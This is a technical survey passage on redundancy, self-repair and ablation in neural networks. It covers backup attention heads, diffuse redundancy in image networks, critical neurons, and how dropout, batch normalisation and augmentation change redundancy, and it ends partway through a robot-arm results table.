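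Self-repair is usually incomplete. Ablating a repaired head still lowered the logit a little on average, but the amount of repair varied widely from word to word, even for a single head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head. Single-unit ablation therefore usually still detects important components, but it understates their effects by varying amounts, so no fixed correction would work.

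### Copies that were always active

Ablating a unit can have little effect because a copy of it was already active, or because another component changes only after the ablation. These cases have different consequences for redundancy.

| Later component | Its contribution before ablating A | Its contribution afterwards | Logit before | Logit afterwards | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that is always active | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
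| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing component | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The always active copy shows no self-repair, since the logit falls by A's full contribution, but the model may still give the right answer because a logit of 1 may be enough. The opposing component shows a good deal of self-repair, although nothing has replaced A. A network can therefore have either self-repair or redundancy without the other. A unit doesn't receive the output of other units in its layer, so it can't respond when one of them is ablated. Redundancy between units in one layer must therefore come from copies that were already active.

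A dormant backup is harder to find. Suppose a unit in a later layer has the activation max(0, u − a), where u is a signal that reaches it directly and a is the activation of the unit it backs up. As long as a equals u, the backup outputs 0 for every input, so it has no mutual information with the answer and ablating it has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that such a unit can look the same as an irrelevant one in every single-unit measurement on the intact network, including its output derivative. The degree of redundancy doesn't count it either, because the information it would use is in u and not in the backup.

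A researcher can tell these cases apart by recording each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. In GPT-2-small, the three name-copying heads and their backups are a mixture of these cases. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups had already been contributing 0.57 to that lead, and their contribution rose to 1.68. Removing the heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

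A second test holds the later components at their outputs from the intact network during the ablation, so that they can't respond to it but still make their normal contribution. When Gong and colleagues did this to the eight backups, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The increase in the backups' output had therefore been compensating for part of the ablation's effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured the contribution E of each later component:

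E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 followed a straight line with a slope clearly different from zero, whereas a component that switched on only after a failure would stay level at first and then rise. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at one half and minus one half, typically to within 9% of a direction's range. In 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, so the component already opposed the signal in the intact model, and ablation removed that opposition.

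These components respond to the ablation in proportion to the change in their input, not through a special response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten GPT-2-small heads that their intervention could reach. In the true-or-false task, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This may be because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the share of opposing components could be quite different elsewhere.

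A drop in suppression by other heads can offset the loss of a unit only while there is suppression left to reduce. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from the language model Pythia-410M. With each removal, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that normally suppress copying became less active. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression remained. A further removal could therefore do more damage than the earlier ones, even if the heads were not copies of each other.

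## How redundant trained networks are

In one image network, a newly trained classifier can do without 90% of a layer's units on one task but only 20% on another. The percentage also changes if the researcher keeps the network's own readout instead of training a new one. A redundancy measurement therefore means little without the task and readout used to obtain it.

### Random subsets of units

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured how many units of an image network's last hidden layer a new classifier can do without. The networks had been trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

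1. Train a linear probe for a new task on all n units and record its accuracy.
2. Choose k units at random, train a new probe on those units alone, and divide its accuracy by that of the full probe.
3. Repeat with other random sets of k units and average the results.
4. Find the smallest k for which the average is at least 90%.

The measure is then

diffuse redundancy = 1 − k/n

Diffuse redundancy is the share of a layer's units that can be removed at random while the probe keeps 90% of its accuracy. The probed layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. Its diffuse redundancy is 0.90 on CIFAR-10, so about 205 random units are enough. On Flowers, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, it is 0.20, so the probe needs about 1,640. These figures are rough because Nanda and colleagues tried only a few subset sizes, with five random subsets of each size.

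| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37) | CIFAR-100 (100) | Flowers (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Tasks with more classes tend to need more units, but the number of classes can't be the only factor. ResNet-50 needs half its units for CIFAR-100 and four fifths for Flowers, which has only two more classes.

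Because the measure is a share of the layer, it also tends to be higher in wide layers. For CIFAR-10, each of the five networks needs between 100 and 205 units, although the widest layer has more than ten times as many units as the narrowest. When the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has only 8 units, a probe needs about 90% of them, so the layer has hardly any redundancy.

The 90% threshold also allows large losses on individual classes. With ten equally common classes, a probe could fail completely on one class, match the full probe on the other nine, and still pass. This matters because Nanda and colleagues found that dropping units reduced accuracy mostly on a few classes.

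### Why random units are enough

Principal components help to explain these results. A layer's first principal component is the direction in which its activity varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on the top k components and compared them with probes on k random units. When k was less than about 20% of the layer's units, the probes on random units did worse. Above that, they did about as well as probes on the top k components, and much better than probes on the k components with the least variation.

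We would expect this if many units are close to weighted sums of others. If a layer of 2,048 units mostly carries 200 independent signals, and each unit mixes them differently, then almost any 200 units are enough to recover the signals, although a single unit carries little information about any one of them. A layer can therefore have high diffuse redundancy without single units holding copies of the answer, and its degree of redundancy, which counts what single units can supply, could be low.

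Using k random weighted sums of all the units worked significantly worse than using k random units, so the number of signals is only part of the explanation. Either the units themselves carry the information in a more convenient form, or the probes were harder to train on the weighted sums.

### Retrained and frozen readouts

A probe trained on the remaining units will usually show more redundancy than the network's own readout, which keeps its old weights. When both readouts are linear and have the same task, the probe could learn those same old weights, so its best weights do at least as well on the training examples. They could do slightly worse on other examples if they fit the training examples too closely.

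Measured redundancy can differ greatly depending on whether the readout is frozen or replaced. For example, a layer might have 1,000 identical units, each with an activation of 1 for a lion and 0 otherwise, and a readout that reports a lion when the sum exceeds 500. With that readout frozen, the network still detects lions after losing 499 units but fails after losing 500. A new readout needs only one unit, so 99.9% of the layer can be removed. The first figure is useful for predicting what happens when units fail in a working network, and the second for deciding how much of a layer to store for a new use.

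Nanda and colleagues also trained the new probe on a different task from the network's own. Telling ten classes apart is easier than telling a thousand apart, so a diffuse redundancy of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean the original classifier would still work with a tenth of its units.

*Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) describes fine-tuning the language model BERT with a classifier that reads only a few of its output numbers. With the best three outputs, test scores nearly matched those from the full output on every task except one, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. But fine-tuning changes BERT's own weights as well as the classifier, so it can move information into the chosen outputs. The result therefore shows how few outputs the task needs after fine-tuning, but doesn't measure how many copies of the answer BERT held beforehand.

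Text embeddings show the effect of the task more directly. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which other programs use to sort, compare or search for texts. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that shortening the embeddings of the model gte-Qwen2 to 256 numbers hardly affected classification, clustering or judgements of similarity, but retrieval (finding the right document for a query) was already worse at 1,024. Retrieval probably needs finer distinctions, since many documents may resemble the right one. The effect of shortening also depends on the model. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), shortening to 128 numbers lowered gte-Qwen2's score by about 0.8 points and E5-large's by about 13, even though 128 numbers are a larger share of E5-large's embedding.

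### Wider and larger networks

Casper and colleagues tested how redundancy changes with width by training image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. They counted redundant units in two ways. First, they kept the network's own readout and counted how many units they could silence at random while at least 80% of the network's answers stayed the same. They called these units prunable. Second, they found how many principal components explained 95% of the variation in a layer, and treated the units beyond that number as linearly dependent on the rest.

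Doubling the width more than doubled the average number of both prunable units and linearly dependent units, except for linearly dependent units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in a ResNet-56 that had learned random labels. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The number of other units also grew, but less than doubled. For example, if a layer with 10 prunable units out of 100 became a layer with 25 out of 200, the number of prunable units would have more than doubled, but 85 of the 100 added units would not be prunable.

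Whether feed-forward layers in language models show a similar pattern depends on the measure. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of dominant directions, divided by the width, falls roughly as the width to the power −0.34, so doubling the width gives only about 1.6 times as many dominant directions. A second measure, which gives more weight to weak directions, grew faster than the width. A wide layer can therefore look redundant by a measure that counts only dominant directions, even if some task depends on the weak ones.

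Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, asked how well one attention head can stand in for another. They removed a head, rescaled the output of a second head in the same layer to bring the model's final output as close as possible to the original, and calculated

substitutability = 1 − (remaining change in output / change after removal alone)

Substitutability is the fraction of the output change from removing one head that rescaling another head undoes. If removing a head changes the output by 0.10 and rescaling another head reduces that change to 0.04, the substitutability is 0.6. With the best substitute for each head and input, average substitutability rose from 0.34 in the smallest of four vision models to 0.60 in the largest. In the language model Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.27 with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 with 14 billion.

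Larger models also have more heads to choose from. When Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidates per head, average substitutability still rose with model size in Qwen2.5, from 0.16 to 0.27, but showed no steady trend in the vision models. They also trained small language models from scratch to separate the effects of width and depth. Doubling the width from 576 to 1,152 raised substitutability from 0.19 to 0.25, while going from 12 to 18 layers left it at about 0.21. The older vision results also linked redundancy to width.

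The absolute values are harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues chose the substitute and its strength separately for each input, knowing the intact model's output. If a model had only two possible outputs, rescaling almost any head could restore the original one, even if the head carried no relevant information. This is harder in the models they tested, which have many possible outputs, but the figures still overstate how well the heads could replace each other without that knowledge. In an image network, the best substitute stayed the same in 83% of cases after a mild colour change, but in only 17% on a different image, so the heads did not come in fixed pairs of copies.

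Ablation studies of language models also suggest more overlap in larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used two models to predict people's judgements of how related two uses of an ambiguous word are. Ablating attention heads reduced the fit to these judgements about 30 times as much in a model with 14 million parameters as in one with 410 million. But the larger model has 16 times as many heads, so each head would matter less on average even if none overlapped.

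*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it also removes groups of heads. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the benefit from repetition in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. Removing the whole community of connected heads they belonged to destroyed nearly all of it. In GPT-2-large, one such community contained 184 of the 720 heads, so the ability may depend on many heads. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads from the same layers did so much damage that the test could not show that the community was special.

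### Synergistic and redundant attention heads

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* compares heads by their activity instead of by the damage from removing them. The study used models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and 60 short prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to requests for a dialogue. Each model wrote 100 tokens in reply to each prompt, while the researchers recorded the size of every head's output at each step. For each pair of heads, they estimated the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one step to the next. A head ranks as synergistic if its average synergy is high relative to its average redundancy.

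Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the study compared experts instead of heads. An expert is one of many feed-forward blocks in a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

The researchers then switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions more than doing so in five random orders. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant heads, or random sets of heads, and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Noise in the synergistic heads hurt performance most, and noise in the redundant heads hurt it least.

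The study takes this last result as a sign that redundancy makes a network robust. But the noise affected all the redundant heads at once, which should have done serious harm if they held several copies of something the model needed for mathematics. The small effect could mean that other heads also carried the information, or that these heads mattered little for the task.

Layer position is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while random sets of heads come from all layers, so the comparison may partly reflect how sensitive different layers are to noise. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within one layer would help separate these explanations. The ranking also uses only the size of each head's output, and two heads' outputs can grow and shrink together while carrying different information.

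The study's definition of redundancy is also uncertain, because its methods section gives Williams and Beer's, whereas *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* mentions minimum mutual information.

Other measurements partly support this difference between layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds that heads in middle layers are more distinct from one another than those in early and late layers. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that a method for improving the image representation in CLIP, a network that matches images with text, switched off fewer heads in the middle layers than elsewhere. In versions of CLIP trained on Chinese text, the switched-off heads were spread more evenly across layers.

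### Indispensable neurons and experts

Large language models can often lose a sizeable share of their neurons and still keep most of their performance. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes removing the least important neurons from the experts of six models. When one version of the method left three quarters of the neurons, the models kept 91 to 98% of their original performance, depending on the model. When it left half, they kept 61 to 88%.

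A few neurons can nevertheless be indispensable as a group. Qin and colleagues searched 21 language models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would make the model collapse, and found sets of between 3 and 45. The set did not consistently grow with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it had 3 neurons in the smallest model, 45 in the 32-billion-parameter model and 3 again in the 72-billion-parameter model. Most of these neurons were in the early and late layers, where attention heads tend to rank as redundant, so a conclusion about a layer's heads may not apply to its neurons.

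Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

Like backups, any one of the four units is enough to prevent collapse. But they don't necessarily hold the same information, because setting units to zero can produce this pattern even if their activations are constant and so carry no information about the input.

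Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found something similar for whole experts. A few experts in the early layers produce extremely large activations, which persist through most later layers and strongly affect where the attention heads attend. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts among 6,144. Removing these three lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 89.6% to 42.4%, but its score on easy science questions only from 79.5% to 76.1%. Removing random experts left both scores almost unchanged.

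Perplexity was a poor measure of this damage. When Su and colleagues removed ten such experts from DeepSeek-R1, its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose much more, from 8.7 to 59.9, but the model could still solve many of the school problems.

Vulnerability also varies between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7b, which answers questions about images, stopped producing text once five neurons were silenced. InstructBLIP, a similar model, collapsed only after losing at least 1,200.

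Small random ablations would almost never reveal such neurons. If three of a model's 1.1 billion neurons are critical, silencing 1,000 at random has about a three-in-a-million chance of hitting any of them. The older vision experiments are less exposed to this problem because they removed large shares of a layer. Dropping 90% of ResNet-50's last hidden layer at random removes any given unit nine times in ten, so no single unit there can be indispensable to a new CIFAR-10 probe. Those experiments are still good evidence that wide image networks have many more units than an easy task needs, and that the surplus grows with width. They don't show that units in earlier layers are equally dispensable, because later layers have to process the output of those units without being retrained.

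## How training changes redundancy

A wide layer can contain redundant units, but whether they develop depends on training. Some training methods directly encourage a network to perform well when units are missing. Others change redundancy only as a side effect, and the size of the change often depends on how redundancy is measured.

Even ordinary training tends to increase redundancy. In Gutknecht and colleagues' digit classifiers, the degree of redundancy rose sharply in all three five-unit layers during the first pass through the training images. It then settled at a lower level in the first of these layers, but dipped and rose again in the two deeper ones. The degree of vulnerability fell over training in every layer of all ten networks.

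### Dropout and just enough copies

Dropout silences a new random selection of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues argue that this encourages a network to copy information, but only up to a point. Suppose dropout silences each unit with probability p. If only one unit holds a piece of information, the network loses it in a fraction p of training steps. If k units hold copies and the readout needs just one of them, the network loses the information only when all k are silent, which has probability pᵏ. Each extra copy takes up a unit that could have done something else, so adding more stops being worthwhile once pᵏ is small.

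The same formula shows how well the copies protect the network when a researcher ablates a random share of the units after training. The table gives the chance of losing every copy.

| Copies | 10% of units ablated | 30% ablated | 60% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 8% |

A network trained with 10% dropout might store only two copies of a feature, since the chance that dropout removes both is only 1%. If a researcher later ablates 60% of the network's units, it loses more than a third of the features stored as two copies.

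Morcos and colleagues tested the argument on digit classifiers trained with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30%. Some had learned the correct labels and others random labels, which a network can only memorise. Both kinds kept nearly all their accuracy on the training images until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks with random labels lost accuracy much faster, as the argument predicts. The networks with correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates. If dropout alone had determined how many copies they held, a higher rate should have given more protection, so they probably had another source of robustness. That source may be the digits themselves, since several strokes of a digit may indicate the same label.

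Gutknecht and colleagues used a milder form of dropout, which silenced exactly one randomly chosen unit of a five-unit layer for each training image. After training, ablating one unit of that layer lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in networks trained without dropout. Before ablation, networks trained with and without dropout were about equally accurate. Dropout reduced the layer's degree of vulnerability to roughly a hundredth of its value without dropout, but the degree of redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers.

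These two results are compatible because a layer can work without any one unit even if none of its units are copies. The three-level lion code, in which any two of the three units give the answer, has zero vulnerability and zero redundancy. Dropout that never silences more than one unit favors a code like this as much as copying. The averages don't show which kind of code the networks learned.

Part of the gain in accuracy may also have come from the readout. The activations in these networks take eight evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, which exclude zero. Without dropout, the next layer therefore first receives a zero when a researcher ablates a unit, whereas with dropout it receives zeros throughout training. This difference can't explain the fall in vulnerability, because Gutknecht and colleagues calculated vulnerability from the activations of intact networks.

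### Tasks that are harder to protect

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units at dropout rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50%. Each network received two input bits and learned either COPY, where the answer is the first bit, or XOR, where the answer is whether the bits differ. Redundancy between pairs of hidden units rose with dropout in both tasks, although the researchers measured redundancy about the next layer's activity rather than directly about the answer.

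They then removed units one at a time, in order of their average synergy with the other units in the layer. With dropout, the COPY networks kept working until more than half of their units had been removed, even when the most synergistic units were removed first. The XOR networks became better at tolerating the loss of their least synergistic units, but removing the most synergistic ones still quickly did serious damage.

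XOR is harder to protect than COPY, probably because it needs at least two kinds of unit in the first hidden layer, and spares of both. No single unit there can be active exactly when the two bits differ, so the network might use one kind that is active when only the first bit is 1 and another that is active when only the second is. If a ten-unit layer has five of each and dropout silences each unit with probability 0.5, the layer loses every unit of at least one kind about 6% of the time. A COPY layer with ten copies of the first bit loses all of them only 0.1% of the time.

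### What copies cost

If dropout makes a network store the same information several times, the network should have less room for anything else. In the COPY networks, dropout reduced the information that the hidden layers took from the irrelevant second bit. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a similar effect by estimating how many features a layer represents. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total feature activity, the effective number of features is

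F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F = 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on several parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. Raising the dropout rate steadily lowered F, by up to half. They suggest that copies of the important features displaced the less important ones. Narrow networks lost the largest share of their features, as we would expect if the number of units limited how many features a network could hold. But accuracy also fell, so some of the missing features may be ones that the networks never learned because dropout silenced so many units.

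### Dropout in wide layers

Dropout seems to matter much less in wide layers. Nanda and colleagues trained eight versions of ResNet-50 with dropout rates from 10 to 80% in the last hidden layer, and a ninth with a penalty on correlations between units. Neither method had much effect on diffuse redundancy, the share of units that a new probe can do without, though the researchers had expected both to increase it. Casper and colleagues found that dropout, data augmentation and a penalty on large weights, separately or together, only modestly affected how the numbers of prunable and linearly dependent units grew with a network's width.

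These results fit the argument about just enough copies if wide layers already have enough of them without dropout. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, while the layers in which dropout clearly affected redundancy or vulnerability had five or ten. The choice of measure may also contribute to the results. Diffuse redundancy uses a newly trained probe, so it can't show whether the network's own readout works better when units are missing. Nanda and colleagues also tried only a few subset sizes, so they could have missed a small change.

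### Random labels and memorisation

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that memorises its training examples should use more of its units than one that learns a general rule, so a random ablation is more likely to remove a unit that its accuracy depends on. To test this, they shuffled varying shares of the labels and trained three kinds of network: a digit classifier, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They ablated increasingly large random sets of units and measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can predict random labels for new images.

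Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although those with more shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with fewer. Morcos and colleagues also added random noise, scaled to each unit's normal variation, to every unit in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. The noise again reduced accuracy more in the networks trained on shuffled labels.

This doesn't show that the networks trained on correct labels held more copies. Suppose a network needs m particular units and fails as soon as it loses one of them. If units are ablated in random order, the network fails, on average, after losing 1/(m + 1) of all its units, which is half if it needs one unit and a tenth if it needs nine. A memorising network could therefore fail sooner because it needs more units, even if neither network has any copies. Memorisation also doesn't prevent redundancy, since Casper and colleagues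 found that networks trained on random labels still developed more prunable and more linearly dependent units as they got wider.

Robustness and generalisation are also linked in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The five that generalised best to new images were more robust to cumulative ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks that generalised better tended to have a larger area under the ablation curve. The networks fell into separate clusters, so part of this relationship may reflect a few distinct kinds of solution, but it also held within clusters.

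Morcos and colleagues trained another 192 networks, with 96 combinations of training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between the area under the ablation curve and accuracy on new images. They also followed a digit classifier through training and found that the area began to shrink when the classifier's losses on training and test images began to diverge. They suggest using the ablation curve to decide when to stop training, since it needs no separate test images. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore differ in robustness to ablation because one has memorised more.

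### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the summed input to each unit during training so that it has a standard mean and spread across each batch of examples. Morcos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation than networks trained without it, even though batch normalisation doesn't silence any units.

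Batch normalisation also made single feature maps less selective for one class, but increased their mutual information with the class. With ten equally common classes, a layer can hold at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about an image's class. If layers with and without batch normalisation hold about the same total, more information in each map means more redundancy. This is stronger evidence of overlapping information than the ablation curves alone.

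The networks without batch normalisation also had some dead feature maps, which are never active. These carry no information and lower the layer's average, but they can't explain the difference in robustness, because removing a dead map does no harm.

### Adversarial training and other objectives

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most misleads the network, and the network learns to give the right answer for the changed image. Nanda and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet with an ordinary one. On all four tasks, a newly trained probe could do without more units from the adversarially trained network than from the ordinary one. The difference was larger when adversarial training limited the overall size of the change to an image than when it limited the change to each pixel separately.

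They also measured how similarly two sets of units arrange the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the adversarially trained network, two random sets, each with 10% of the layer's units, had a similarity of about 0.8. In the ordinary network, each set had to include 20% of the units to reach a similar value.

A possible explanation is that adversarial training stops the network from using details that a tiny change to the input can alter. The layer would then carry fewer independent signals, and a smaller random sample of units could recover them. Diffuse redundancy compares each subset of units with the full layer of the same network, so it can rise when the full layer loses information as well as when units gain it.

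The feature counts of Bereska and colleagues support this explanation only in some conditions. With two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, up to doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. The layer that Nanda and colleagues studied is wide, but its network was trained to distinguish a thousand classes, so these results don't predict whether the layer gained or lost features.

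Nanda and colleagues also tested Matryoshka training, which requires the first 8 units of a layer to solve the task by themselves, then the first 16, and so on up to the whole layer. With very few units, the first units of such a network outperformed random units from ordinary networks, but the gap soon closed as the number of units grew. Random units from the Matryoshka network also did well, although its training didn't require this. Training on a larger, more varied version of ImageNet produced more diffuse redundancy than training the same architectures on the standard version.

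### Starting weights

Casper and colleagues found that image classifiers had more prunable units when their initial weights had low variance, and more linearly dependent units when the variance was higher. They compared three standard initialization schemes: Glorot, LeCun and He. Between two layers of equal width, He initialization gives the weights twice the variance that Glorot does. Drawing the weights from uniform instead of normal distributions gave similar results, so the variance seems to matter more than the shape of the distribution.

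A possible reason is that a unit whose outgoing weights start small contributes little unless training increases them, so removing it does little harm. A unit whose outgoing weights start larger may still contribute substantially to the next layer after training, so removing it changes the output even if the unit has copies.

The training data also affect redundancy. Small networks trained on artificial examples with 10,000 unrelated inputs had far fewer prunable units when they started from high-variance weights than in the other conditions. Researchers comparing two training methods by ablation should therefore use the same initialisation scheme for both and repeat the comparison with several random starts.

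### Disturbing units and varying inputs

Data augmentation changes the training examples, for instance by rotating, cropping or adding noise to images. Duplicate units generally don't protect a network against these changes, though they do protect it against dropout, which disturbs the units themselves.

Training with noise that is independent in each unit favors redundant copies of a feature, but training with noise in the input does not. Suppose a feature z is +1 or −1 equally often, and nine units each carry z plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one unit's activity matches z 84% of the time, and the sign of the nine units' sum matches it 99.9% of the time. If the noise is instead in the input, and all nine units compute z from that input in the same way, they all make the same errors. Their sum is then right only 84% of the time, however many copies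 there are. To do better, the network has to compute z differently, for example by averaging over more pixels, and a single unit can do that.

The digit classifiers of Gutknecht and colleagues trained with noise even without dropout, because each network randomly rounded every unit's activation to one of the two nearest permitted levels, independently of the other units. Some of the redundancy that developed during training without dropout may therefore have been a response to this rounding.

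Adding noise to the input trains a network to give the same response to different versions of an image. Researchers often describe this as a collapse of the unwanted variation. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) point out that this describes the response to altered images and leaves open how training changes the response to clean ones. They trained versions of the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise in the images, then compared the networks' responses to 10,000 clean images. The representation changed smoothly as the training noise increased, and regularly enough that a linear model could use a network's responses to clean images alone to predict how much noise it had trained with.

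Their comparison can't show whether the noise created copies, because it treats two representations as identical if one is a rotated version of the other. For example, one layer might have two units with activities z and 0, and another might have two units that both have activity 0.71z. Rotating the first layer by 45 degrees gives the second, so the distance between them is zero, even though the first has one source of z and the second has two. The experiments of Casper and colleagues provide more direct evidence about redundancy. Augmentation had a modest effect in them, which suggests that varying the images does not create many copies.

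Augmentation can still encourage a network to learn backup features if it sometimes hides the ones the network would otherwise rely on. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of training in which augmentation, with some probability, greatly weakens one of the features that identify an image's class. It proves that a network trained this way learns more diverse features. For example, a network might learn to recognise lions only by their manes. If cropping often removes the mane, the network also has to learn the tail or the paws. A complete picture of a lion then contains several features that the network can use to identify the class. These features are redundant for that purpose, even though the units that detect them are not copies of each other.

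A network can also become robust to noisy inputs without depending much on spare branches. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) describes a network that detects events in sensor data and has eight parallel branches called arms and three called hearts. Its training randomly silenced sensors and also prepared it to run with any subset of the branches. The study scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with noise about three times as powerful as the signal. The full network scored 0.899, and it still scored 0.853 with only one arm and one heart. A version that had all its branches but was trained without silencing any sensors scored 0.603. Training on disrupted inputs therefore contributed far more to noise tolerance than the spare branches did, although the remaining arm and heart may have had some redundancy among their own units.

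By the same reasoning, randomising the colours in a robot simulator should mainly train a policy to ignore colour. The randomisation would train the policy to use spare sources of information only if it sometimes hid a cue the policy would otherwise depend on.

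## Domain randomisation: the robot-arm experiment

Dai and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with and without randomised visuals, then silenced one feature map at a time and counted how many targets the arms still reached. In December 2019 they concluded that randomisation had made the networks' representations more redundant, but in a revision two months later they concluded that the results did not support this. The change depended on how well the arms had performed with no feature maps silenced.

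### Two arms and eight training settings

The first robot, Fetch, has a seven-joint arm and reaches for a target within a 21 by 31 cm area on a table. At each step, its agent moves the gripper by up to 5 cm along each of three axes. The second robot, Jaco, is an assistive arm whose target can be anywhere in a cube 40 cm wide. Its agent sets the speeds of six joints, so it also has to learn how the joints together move the hand. Jaco's task is harder for this reason, and because the arm's uniform appearance makes the hand harder to locate.

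Both agents receive a colour camera image of 64 by 64 pixels and act about seven times a second. Neither receives the target's coordinates. Some agents also get the positions, angles and velocities of the joints, which roboticists call proprioceptive input. The others have to find both the target and their own arm in the image.

Dai and colleagues trained agents on two robots, with randomised or fixed visuals and with or without joint readings, which made eight settings. They trained five agents in each setting, using different random seeds, for a total of 40. Training lasted up to 20 million time steps, equivalent to about five weeks of movement on a real arm. Randomisation changed the appearance of the robot, table, floor and sky, but not the target or the physics.

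The image passes through two convolutional layers and then a fully connected layer. A recurrent layer then carries information from one time step to the next. A final layer produces probabilities for the possible actions and an estimate of future reward. The joint readings enter after the convolutional layers, so ablating a convolutional unit can't remove them.

In the tests, the arm had three seconds to reach each target on a fixed grid, which had 80 targets for Fetch and 250 for Jaco. The table gives the share of targets reached with nothing ablated, averaged over the five agents in each setting. "Clean" means the simulator's standard visuals, and "noise" means the same images with random noise added. In the last column, the robot was invisible. None of the agents had trained with noise or an invisible robot.

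| Robot | Randomised visuals | Joint readings | Clean | Noise | Invisible robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.000 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.000 |
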